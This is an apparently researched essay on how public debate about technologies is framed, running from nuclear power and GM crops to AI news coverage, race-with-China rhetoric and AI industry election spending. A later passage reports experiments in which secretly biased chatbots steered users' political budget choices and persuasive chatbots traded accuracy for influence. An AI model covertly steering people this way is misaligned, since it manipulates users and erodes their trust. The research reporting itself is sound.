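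An agency's mandate explains why it asks a narrow question, but not why nobody else asks a wider one, since legislators write the mandate and can change it. Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993 requires officials to consider a GM organism's benefit to society as well as its safety. In Britain, the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, held from 1983 to 1985, examined whether the country needed the station at all. The inspector recommended building it, which shows that an inquiry can consider need without blocking a project.

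### Nuclear power

In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani traced the American argument about nuclear power through television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns from 1945 until after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. They sorted this material into "packages", each a central idea with its own slogans and images.

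| Package | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Progress | Nuclear power brings growth, and its opponents are afraid of change |
| Energy independence | It frees the country from foreign oil |
| Public accountability | Companies run it for profit and escape public control |
| Soft paths | Society should choose small-scale, renewable energy and waste less |
| Not cost-effective | It costs more than it is worth |
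| Runaway | People have started something that they cannot control |
| Devil's bargain | The benefits are real, but so is the terrible price |

For two decades after 1945, "progress" had no serious rival. Commentators contrasted the peaceful atom with the bomb, which made nuclear power look like the good half of a frightening discovery. The partial meltdown of a reactor near Detroit in October 1966 attracted little attention. The other packages became prominent in the 1970s, after the environmental movement had grown and Arab states had cut off oil. When the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, happened in March 1979, journalists already had several ways to describe it. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* says that Chernobyl then strengthened the themes of runaway technology and public accountability, and that few reports mentioned the better safety record of American plants.

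So questions about ownership and need did reach a large American audience, and officials didn't have to invite them. But this took a generation, and by then the country had built or ordered many of its reactors. "Runaway" is also a limited kind of dissent, because it describes a loss of control without suggesting what else people might do.

Public opinion shifted along with the coverage. A majority of Americans supported nuclear power through 1976. According to Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, a Harris poll in October 1978 found that 56 percent of people opposed a plant in their own community and 35 percent favored one, a sharp reversal of earlier results. When another poll repeated the question soon after the Three Mile Island accident, the answers had hardly changed. The accident cannot explain the shift because the shift came first, but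 the available packages had changed early enough to have contributed. Gamson and Modigliani did not claim that the change in packages caused the shift. They thought media discourse and public opinion influenced each other, and rising costs or local protests could have affected both.

Supporters of the nuclear industry can reasonably argue that ignorance also contributes to opposition. De Kirby and Nordhaus (2022), in *Nuclear Cognition*, say that Americans tend to confuse nuclear energy with nuclear weapons, overestimate the danger of accidents and waste, and underestimate how safely the plants have run. If they are right, some opposition rests on mistakes that are worth correcting, whatever else people care about.

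In Britain, people's answers about nuclear power could depend on the options they were given. The psychologist Nick Pidgeon described attitudes there as "reluctant acceptance", according to the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022). In surveys in the 2000s, many people said they would accept new nuclear stations if these helped to fight climate change, but most preferred renewable energy when it was also an option. A government that asked only about nuclear stations could report public consent without revealing that preference.

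### Britain debates GM crops

*GM Nation?*, a debate that the British government sponsored in summer 2003, was an unusually serious attempt to let the public choose the questions. It began with the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, an advisory body whose members held a range of views on GM crops. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues recount in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (2005) that in 2001 the commission asked for an open process to decide whether farmers should grow these crops commercially, "within a framework which extends to broader questions". The government agreed the following year. It also ordered separate reviews of the science and the economics.

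An independent board ran the debate. Its chairman, Malcolm Grant, says in The Open University's *GM* that the board wanted to avoid the usual consultation, "a sort of instruction and half-listen exercise". In November 2002 the board held eight workshops, each with 16 to 20 ordinary people, to find out how they thought about the subject before anyone gave them a list of issues. A ninth workshop was for people already involved in the controversy. The contractors grouped what people raised under six headings: food, choice, information, uncertainty and trust, ethics, and what the technology was for and where it was heading.

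The main debate lasted only six weeks. About 20,000 people attended some 650 meetings, from large professionally run events to evenings in village halls. The economic review appeared a week before the debate ended and the science review a few days after it ended, so most participants had to argue without the evidence the government had promised them.

The board concluded that people were generally uneasy. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) notes that the unease went beyond whether GM food was safe to eat. People distrusted the government and multinational companies, and asked who would profit. They also often asked about safety, which counts against the idea that officials had imposed the subject on them.

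The dispute over how well participants represented the country began at once. They returned more than 36,500 questionnaires. *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, a page on the campaign site GMWatch, reports that 54 percent never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain, 2 percent would accept them in any circumstances, and only 8 percent were happy to eat GM food. Participants had chosen to attend a meeting or visit a website, and opponents of GM crops had more reason to take part.

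Rowe and his colleagues, the debate's official and unpaid evaluators, checked the results by commissioning a survey from the polling company MORI. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that interviewers questioned a representative sample of 1,363 people at home just after the debate. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) puts opposition to GM food in this sample at 36 percent. The debate had clearly exaggerated the strength of feeling, but it was right that opponents outnumbered supporters, who made up only about 13 percent of the sample. Many of the rest had no firm view.

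The board had tried to anticipate the problem by recruiting 77 people from a cross-section of the population. They met twice, two weeks apart, and read about GM crops in between. They became more aware of possible benefits, for example in medicine, but also more worried about the risks. The board inferred that there was no silent majority in favour, but the evidence for this was weak because the group was small and had spent two weeks following the subject in a largely hostile press.

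In March 2004 the government announced that it would accept one GM maize in principle and oppose GM beet and oilseed rape. It based the distinction on large field trials that compared wildlife in GM and conventional fields. The maize did well partly because most of the conventional maize had been treated with atrazine, a weedkiller so harsh that the European Union was about to ban it. This comparison was close to Stirling's question about the worst current practice. Bayer, which owned the maize, soon withdrew it, saying the government's conditions made it uneconomic.

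Rowe and colleagues judged that the debate had only a minor influence, and found no clear sign that it contributed to the policy that followed. The public had framed the debate, but the government made its decision within terms set by the law and the field trials. Levidow (2022) found similarly that other public assessments of GM crops helped to hold governments to account for how they regulated the crops, but not for the choice to develop them. A defender of the government could say that it had promised only to listen, and that 20,000 volunteers had no right to decide for everyone else.

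### Europe's resistance

The scarcity of GM crops in Europe suggests that industry and officials do not control public opinion on technology. Monsanto and its European competitors wanted to sell the crops, and the United States government, the European Commission and Tony Blair's government in Britain all broadly supported them. But opposition rose in much of Europe during the late 1990s. British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and in June 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals, which largely stopped until 2004. The *Daily Mail*, a conservative newspaper that depends on advertising, campaigned against "Frankenstein food".

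The propaganda model can explain some of this, because it allows for open coverage when elites are divided. European elites were divided over GM food, since supermarkets and organic farmers had different interests from seed companies. However, the order of events does not fit the model well. Supermarkets had sold a clearly labelled GM tomato paste from 1996 and withdrew it after customers turned against GM food, so public opinion seems to have divided the elite at least as much as the other way round.

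The companies did not lose everything, because European farmers went on feeding their animals imported GM soya. Shoppers seldom noticed, since the law did not require a label on the meat. For years, governments that objected to GM crops on other grounds had to present their objections as concerns about safety. In 2015, about sixteen years after governments began blocking the crops, the European Union changed the law so that a country could forbid cultivation for wider reasons, such as farm policy or social and economic effects. Seventeen countries soon did so across their whole territory.

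### Nanotechnology

After the quarrel over GM crops, British scientists and officials wanted to consult people earlier about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended a public dialogue before people had formed firm opinions. The following year, a citizens' jury in West Yorkshire, backed by Greenpeace, the *Guardian* and two universities, heard witnesses over several weeks, though no particular decision depended on its advice. The jurors wanted clear labels and safety tests, but they also said what the technology should be used for, such as medicine and renewable energy.

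A smaller exercise in 2008 had more effect. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds much of Britain's physical science, asked groups of people about medical uses of nanotechnology before it invited bids for research money. Participants liked the idea of better prevention and earlier diagnosis, but were wary of devices that would diagnose and treat a patient automatically, because these took decisions away from people. The council took these views into account when it decided what to fund. Participants could influence the purpose of the research because the council had money it had not yet allocated. The agenda did not include whether to spend that money on nanotechnology at all.

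Early consultation assumes that people will form sensible views once they have balanced information. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested the effect of such information in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009). They surveyed more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Some said straight away whether its benefits would outweigh its risks, and others first read two short paragraphs, one on possible benefits and one on possible risks.

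The researchers had also measured people's values. "Hierarchical individualists" respect authority and dislike interference with business, while "egalitarian communitarians" worry about inequality and think society should look after its members. Among people who had not read the paragraphs, an estimated 61 percent of each group expected more benefit than risk. Among those who had read them, the estimates were 86 percent for the individualists and 23 percent for the communitarians.

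This is a problem for the deficit model, because people's views moved further apart after they were given the same facts. It also casts doubt on a common argument for telling the public more. The Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, welcomed a 2025 survey in which people who often come across science were more positive about it. But Kahan's team found that Americans who already knew about nanotechnology tended to have values that favour new technology in general. They may have learned about nanotechnology because they already liked new technology.

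The experiment asked only about risks and benefits. Kahan explains the gap in perceived risk by arguing that people's values affect which facts they find believable. Wynne's work suggests that communitarians who distrusted the companies may have had no way to say so except by rating the risks as high. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by first asking some participants for their views on who should own and control the technology. If the gap then shrank, the narrow question would have produced part of it.

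### The 14-day rule

British policy on embryo research began with the question of whether the work should go ahead at all, which the GM decision avoided. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, and in 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider the social, ethical and legal implications as well as the science. Its members included doctors, lawyers, a theologian and social workers.

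In 1984 the Warnock Committee recommended that the law should allow research on human embryos, but only up to 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. The committee set the limit in days because anyone can count them, while embryos reach a given stage at slightly different times. It answered a moral question with a rule as clear as any safety standard, which weakens the argument that only questions about risk give regulators a basis for clear rules.

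Three of the 16 members opposed all embryo research and published their reasons. Seven, including those three, opposed creating embryos specially for research. Parliament was also divided. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to stop all embryo research, but supporters of research used up the time it needed to pass. Scientists and patients' groups then campaigned for five years. In a free vote in 1990, MPs supported research within the 14-day limit by 364 to 193.

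The debate had limits of its own. The committee accepted fertility treatment from the start, and campaigners for research began to call the early embryo a "pre-embryo", a term their opponents regarded as a trick. The rule was also easier to agree to because it barely restricted scientists at the time. Until 2016, nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for nearly as long as the rule allowed.

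### What got the question heard?

Critics of late consultation are right that timing matters. By 2003 companies had already developed seeds and were awaiting approval, while embryo research in 1982 had few investors with money at stake. But an early debate is of little use if nobody is offering an alternative. Americans could have discussed the purpose of nuclear power in the 1950s, and mostly didn't.

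The sponsor's remit seems to matter more. Warnock's committee could propose a law, and the research council could redirect its own money. The board of *GM Nation?* could only report to ministers, who had narrow legal grounds for refusing a crop. But remits themselves depend on political and commercial circumstances. The government that gave Warnock a broad remit knew that many MPs had strong religious or moral views about embryos, and no company's business plan depended on the answer.

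When officials did not ask what a technology was for, organised opponents sometimes forced them to address the question. Stirling, O'Donovan and Ayre (2018), in *Which Way?*, argue that social movements have often redirected technology more than orderly policy debates have, and cite the building of city sewers in the nineteenth century as an example. But opponents may need their target to be weak already. *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* (2001) argues that the American movement emerged after changes in financial and energy markets had put the industry in trouble. When politicians rushed to defend the industry, people saw whom to blame.

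Public values help explain which technologies meet such opposition. Many people already had convictions about embryos and food, but hardly anyone had any about very small particles, and nanotechnology never produced a comparable movement. There are too few cases to separate these causes cleanly. In Europe, though, consultation alone did little to stop GM crops. Shoppers who refused to buy the food and governments that refused to approve the seed had much more effect.

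## Who sets the terms of public debate about AI?

A company needs official approval to sell a GM seed, which gives a government the chance to consult the public first, but OpenAI needed no one's approval to release its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. People have argued about AI mostly in the news, in legislatures and in election campaigns, where no sponsor sets the question beforehand. Researchers studying who shapes that argument have usually started by counting the people journalists quote.

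### Who gets quoted?

In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives, and 12 percent mentioned Elon Musk. Journalists often presented an AI product as the solution to a public problem, such as cancer, but rarely asked whether it was the best solution.

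The Oxford Internet Institute's press release *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) says that 33 percent of articles relied on industry sources, while Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* says that 33 percent of the unique sources came from industry. Nielsen was one of the researchers, and his version better fits the factsheet's summary, which describes industry as the origin of "a plurality of sources". Both accounts give industry almost twice the share of academia, and the press release adds that it had six times the share of government.

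In Bennett's study of Nicaragua, by contrast, officials dominated the news. Reporters who index their coverage to official debate have little to follow when officials have hardly begun to argue, as with AI in Britain in 2018. Herman and Chomsky's account of sourcing still applies, with technology companies replacing the Pentagon as the cheap and dependable source of news.

Industry was more prominent still in the *New York Times*. Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that 67 percent of the people quoted in a sample of the newspaper's AI articles from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. *Selective Perspectives*, the report behind her article, puts civil society organisations at 6 percent. The newspaper tended to call company employees "AI experts", but it called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

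Barakat does not say how many stories she read, and three months is a short period. Musk sued OpenAI during those months, which would have put company people in the news whatever reporters thought of them. The *New York Times* had itself sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in the last week of December 2023, so a newspaper can clearly quote a company's people often and still be hostile to the company.

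### Critical coverage with few critics in it

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that elite American newspapers wrote about AI cautiously. They coded 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Few articles made grandiose promises, and more described AI as a disappointment. The coverage was still mildly favourable, with benefits outweighing costs in 46 percent of the articles and costs outweighing benefits in 37 percent.

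The balance depended a good deal on who was in the article. An article that cited several kinds of people counts in several rows.

| Who the article cited | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone from a company | 155 | 51% | 30% |
| Researcher or programmer outside a company | 134 | 43% | 34% |
| Politician or official | 35 | 14% | 63% |
| Former company employee | 32 | 31% | 56% |
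| Activist | 8 | 13% | 88% |

This does not prove that activists make articles critical, because a reporter who has already decided to write about biased software is more likely to call an activist.

The study also helps explain how coverage can be critical even when industry dominates its sources. Vicsek and her colleagues picked out 52 articles that cited only people with a stake in the product under discussion. About a fifth of these still focused mainly on drawbacks, because the journalists supplied the criticism themselves. The share was 38 percent in the *New York Times* but only 7 percent in the *Wall Street Journal*. People who work for companies can also be critical, especially of their rivals.

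Later coverage looks more negative, at least in North America. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to rate 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI and the rest were a comparison group. The models rated about 33 percent of North American articles on AI as negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent elsewhere. But they also rated about 41 percent of the North American comparison articles as negative. Piper and Pearman conclude that North American journalists are negative in general rather than especially negative about AI.

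I'd treat

 that conclusion with some caution. The prompts printed in the paper ask how a story represents AI, which is an odd question about articles chosen because AI was not a central topic. If the models answered it for both groups, the 41 percent does not measure the general gloom of North American news. Piper and Pearman also found that North American articles on AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson, and that the gap shrank to 5.0 points once they accounted for negative sentiment. But a story that warns about AI will usually get a negative rating for that very reason, so the adjustment may remove some of the concern it was supposed to isolate.

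Neither study measures the range of options that newspapers discuss. A newspaper could run ten articles criticizing companies for releasing AI carelessly, and a coder would record a very negative tone even if all ten recommended the same safety tests. Zaller and Chiu's study had the same limitation.

The articles that Vicsek and her colleagues read show that coverage can be critical of AI and still address a narrow range of questions. More than half mentioned the technology's shortcomings, and about a quarter raised bias or inequality. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned the fear of massive job losses. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and then usually as examples of hype. A regular reader would have learned that AI was clunky and sometimes unfair, but would seldom have come across the question of whether anyone should try to build a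 system more capable than people.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company executives signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Critics replied that this focus diverts attention from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. They also said the diversion suits AI companies because rules about a speculative future cost them less than rules about the products they sell now. This is an accusation of agenda control, and part of it can be tested.

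Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content would differ between groups. All participants then rated what AI might do.

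The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of present harms mostly did not fall, although they should have if the headlines also distracted people from those harms.

| Rating of present harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
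| How likely they are (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How much impact they would have (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The 0.42 drop in May is what the critics would predict, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests (p = 0.051). It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. The p-value for June implies a margin of error of about ±0.3, so a true fall of 0.4 would be hard to reconcile with that result. The 0.18 rise in February is the only effect in the table that clearly survived the correction.

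This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people dismiss bias or job losses. Participants in every group, even those who had just read about extinction, thought present harms were the more likely. But the control group had read nothing about AI. Any alarming story about AI might raise worry about the technology in general, which could hide some distraction from present harms. Comparing people who read five stories about present harms with people who read three of those and two about extinction would better show what happens when coverage of one subject displaces coverage of another.

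The accusation also concerns institutions more than individuals. A survey respondent can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, but a front page has room for only a few stories, and a legislative committee has a limited number of hearing days. An editor could drop a story on biased hiring software to make room for one on extinction even if readers' concerns had not changed.

Government actions in late 2023 give mixed evidence on whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. At the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, three of the four sessions on risks dealt with misuse, unexpected leaps in capability or loss of control. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed the same week, covered discrimination, privacy, fraud and jobs as well as catastrophic misuse. Neither shows what officials would have done if nobody had been talking about extinction.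 Researchers could learn more by repeating King and colleagues' experiment with stories on extinction and counting how much other outlets then wrote about present harms.

Campaigners may have reasons to talk less about extinction. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. It recommends building support for AI rules around these everyday concerns. If campaigners follow that advice, worry about present harms will help put catastrophic risk on the agenda, which is nearly the reverse of critics' fear that talk of catastrophe would distract from present harms.

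### "It's coming anyway"

People who argue about extinction and people who argue about bias can both assume that companies will keep building more powerful AI whatever anyone decides. That makes this assumption a better candidate than either risk for a premise that limits public debate.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit found that critical journalism, as well as promotion, presented AI's arrival as unavoidable. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they studied coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. The newspapers often compared AI to nuclear weapons, reported struggles over who would control it, and treated its course as uncertain. Magalhães thinks this coverage served the big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people calling for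 radical resistance.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) reports that industry witnesses at the US Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 frequently suggested that AI's development was unavoidable. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, never said so outright but took it for granted throughout his testimony. Senator Richard Blumenthal concluded that attempts to pause or curb AI were not feasible. Yet the witnesses included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers who had signed a letter in 2023 asking for a pause of at least six months. This suggests that inviting dissenters to testify may not be enough to put their proposals on the agenda.

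Blumenthal may have been right. Other countries and companies might well have carried on during an American pause, and people can share a premise because the evidence supports it. But predictions about politics are unusual in that believing them can make them come true. If every legislator expects a pause to fail, none will spend time drafting one, much as the school administrators in Springdale kept quiet about grievances they expected to lose. (Proposals to slow or ban AI development did later reach national politics.)

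There is less evidence that the premise has spread to the public. *UK Compass*, a report on British attitudes to AI, says that the most common metaphor among politicians and other elites describes AI as "a journey" or "a path forward". A journey has a destination, so the metaphor leaves little room for deciding against AI. It accounted for only 2.3 percent of how the public talked about AI, and people were more likely to mention brains, machines, monsters and fakes.

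An experiment described by UC Merced comes close to testing the premise. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults, some of whom read about the rapid progress of systems like ChatGPT. Those readers expected automation somewhat sooner, but their views on policy hardly changed. Simply hearing that AI is close will therefore probably not lead people to demand rules or to give up on them. But expecting automation soon is different from believing it is unavoidable. A direct test would give everyone the same forecast and tell only some of them that it depends on decisions governments have yet to make.

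### A race with China

American politicians who want fewer rules often say that the country is in a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to win was to out-innovate China and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The paper argues that this story limits what governments will consider at home and reduces international agreements to statements of principle. The story is older than ChatGPT. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four common ways of presenting AI, and found that competition between countries was more common than killer robots, an economic gold rush or a world without work.

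The premise of an AI race has also been useful to both parties. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that President Trump has declared a race for "global dominance" in AI, and that President Biden stressed keeping the technology away from adversaries such as China. Politicians in either party could therefore accuse the other of losing the race without asking whether there is one.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, some people who tell the story sincerely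 believe it, and others want government contracts, looser regulation or returns on their investments. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, called it an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done.

Defenders of the race story can reasonably reply that the Chinese government published a plan in 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and that a government secretly pursuing superintelligence would not announce it. But this supports the claim that countries are competing in AI generally, which few people deny. The argument against regulation usually needs the stronger claim that whoever first reaches some decisive system will win, and that safety rules would stop the United States from getting there first.

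Many Americans do not seem to accept the stronger claim. In June 2026, Pew found that 43 percent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI (54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports stronger support in an October 2025 survey, especially among people who knew more about AI. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in an April 2026 poll preferred stricter rules even if these might give China the lead.

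The question in that poll borrows part of the race story, even though the result seems to go against it. Voters had to choose between safety and staying ahead, so both answers accepted that rules could make the country lose its lead. Someone who thinks that careful testing would help American companies, or that no race is going on, could not say so. As with the 1982 poll on Vietnam, the result cannot show how many people accept the question's premise.

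GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early survey experiment with a similar problem. Some Americans read that the United States should invest to stay ahead of China in an AI arms race, and others read that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. But everyone, including people who read neither message, first read that leading analysts believed an arms race was beginning. The experiment could therefore compare arguments about the race, but it couldn't measure the effect of believing in one. Leaving that sentence out for a random half of the participants would have tested the shared premise directly.

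One-sided messages about AI can affect views on regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told some of the 2,142 Americans in their study about AI's possible benefits for the environment. They became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI. Chong and Druckman's work suggests that the effect would shrink if they also heard about the electricity that data centres use.

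### What does the industry's money buy?

Technology companies try to influence officials directly as well as through the news. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Election spending soon far exceeded these sums. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that super PACs backed by the AI industry were trying to block state rules on AI and punish the lawmakers who proposed them.

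The Intercept's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked AI-related spending in the midterm elections. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's figures, which show that the two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. One network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. The other, Public First, favours regulation and received $20 million from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. About two-fifths of the primary money, $21.3 million, went on one candidate, Alex Bores. He had written an AI bill in the New York legislature and was running for Congress, but lost in June.

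Some of the advertisements against Bores attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, rather than his AI bill. A campaign like this could discourage AI regulation without persuading any voters to oppose it. Politicians elsewhere might notice what happened to Bores and avoid the subject, as people in Gary did when they expected U.S. Steel to object. His defeat does not prove that other politicians were deterred, or that the advertisements caused him to lose. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Researchers could test for a deterrent effect by checking whether state legislators with competitive primaries became less likely than their colleagues to sponsor AI bills after June 2026.

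By Sledge's count, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in late October. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans the super PACs had backed then lost. These candidates could have lost for reasons unrelated to AI, so the results are weak evidence about what voters thought of the money.

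Public opinion is stronger evidence that industry has not controlled the debate. In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 17 percent of Americans expected AI to be good for the country, 42 percent expected it to be bad, and 65 percent said the government was regulating it too little. These results do not refute the propaganda model, because the elite was divided, and AI companies were by then paying for opposing campaigns. But they do count against the simpler idea that whoever dominates news sourcing gets the public opinion it wants, since the AI industry supplies so many of the people reporters quote.

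Coverage in China follows the official line more closely. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises a study by Carolijn van Noort, which found that Chinese state-aligned media wrote about AI with pride and optimism and almost never presented it as a risk. American readers do see some coverage of the risks.

### Chatbots as editors

AI companies also run a growing share of the services through which people learn about AI and other subjects. Someone who asks a chatbot about the news gets a summary of sources and arguments that the chatbot has selected, and may never see the articles it left out.

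In January 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, published an analysis of the sources four AI tools used to answer 100 questions about the news. ChatGPT cited the *Guardian* in more than half of its answers. Neither ChatGPT nor Google's Gemini cited the BBC, the most widely used news source in Britain, which had tried to stop AI companies from using its material. The *Guardian*'s owner had a licensing agreement with OpenAI, which may explain the paper's prominence, but so may the fact that its website is free to read. Either way, commercial and technical arrangements can determine which newspapers a chatbot draws on, and its users are unlikely to notice.

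Newspapers are only part of what chatbots use. The Decoder's *One in four quotes in AI chatbot responses comes from journalism* describes a count by Muck Rack, which sells software to publicists, based on millions of queries to four AI services. A separate analysis found that Facebook and Reddit were among the sources Google's AI summaries cited most. Counts of links and quotations cannot show which of an article's arguments reached the reader.

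AI-written arguments can change opinions. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* describes an experiment in which such messages moved support for various policies by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and labelling them as AI-written did not stop people from believing them. In a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with chatbots. The chatbots were most persuasive when their replies included many facts and pieces of evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In both studies the text openly argued for a position, unlike an ordinary news summary.

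In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues tested something close to the quiet selection of topics. They asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to divide a city's budget among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans, and to talk to a chatbot before finalizing the amounts. The researchers secretly instructed some chatbots to lean left or right. In one conversation, a conservative chatbot steered discussion away from education and welfare and towards veterans and safety. People shifted their budgets towards the chatbot's bias, even when it conflicted with their own party's views.

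So a chatbot's choice of considerations can influence its users, at least over a few minutes and on questions they have not thought much about. The experiment did not vary the premises of the task. Every chatbot discussed the same four services, and none suggested cutting the total or asking residents what else they wanted. The participants had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

Someone with that suspicion can ask a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, what its answer left out or what somebody who rejected the whole question would say, and will often get a good reply within seconds. But few people may think to ask, just as few of the students in Chen and Yang's study looked for foreign news unprompted.

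## How do excluded questions get into public debate?

Questions that respectable people once refused to discuss sometimes become part of ordinary politics. Commentators often describe this as a shift in the *Overton window*, the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without being thought extreme. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, and called it the Window of Political Possibilities. In one of the center's examples, campaigners spent decades arguing for tough penalties for drunk driving. All 50 states now have such penalties, and a politician who proposed weakening them would be very unpopular.

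According to the Mackinac Center's website, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window*, the window moves "when ideas change in the society that elects" politicians. Chomsky instead thinks powerful interests set the limits of debate. The center also uses the window to explain what think tanks do, which is to argue for policies that politicians are afraid to talk about. Think tanks depend on donors, so if rich people can pay for arguments that change society's ideas, they can help move the window, and the two accounts overlap.

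The window explains nothing if the only evidence that a policy lies outside it is that politicians avoid the policy. Hallin's sphere of deviance has the same problem. The center's definition suggests a solution because it refers to what politicians *believe* they can support and still win, and researchers can measure those beliefs. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found that American state politicians in both parties, but especially Republicans, thought their voters were more conservative than they were. So a popular policy can lie outside the window, and it can enter once politicians learn what voters think, even if voters' opinions haven't changed.

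### People who keep quiet

Voters also misjudge one another's views. Kuran's *Now Out of Never* uses an example to show how suddenly hidden opposition to a government can surface. Ten people dislike their government, but each will protest only once a certain share of the ten is protesting. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. The first person protests alone, which brings the share to 10 percent, and nobody joins because the next two people will protest only at 20 percent.

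Then some small annoyance lowers the second person's threshold to 10 percent. She joins, which brings the protest to 20 percent of the group. The third person then joins as well, and the protest grows until it includes nine of the ten. If the third person's threshold had been 30 percent, the protest would have stopped at two people. An observer could not have told these two groups apart beforehand, since each had one protester.

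In *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin tested whether people speak up when they learn that others agree with them. Shortly before the 2016 presidential election, they offered people in eight strongly Republican states the chance to send a dollar of the researchers' money to an anti-immigration group. Of those who could choose anonymously, 54 percent sent the dollar, compared with 34 percent of those told that a researcher might contact them about their choice.

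The researchers told another set of participants that Donald Trump was certain to win their state. In this group the gap almost vanished, with 47 percent giving in private and 46 percent in public. The news made people less afraid of what others would think, but it does not seem to have made them more hostile to immigration, since private giving did not rise.

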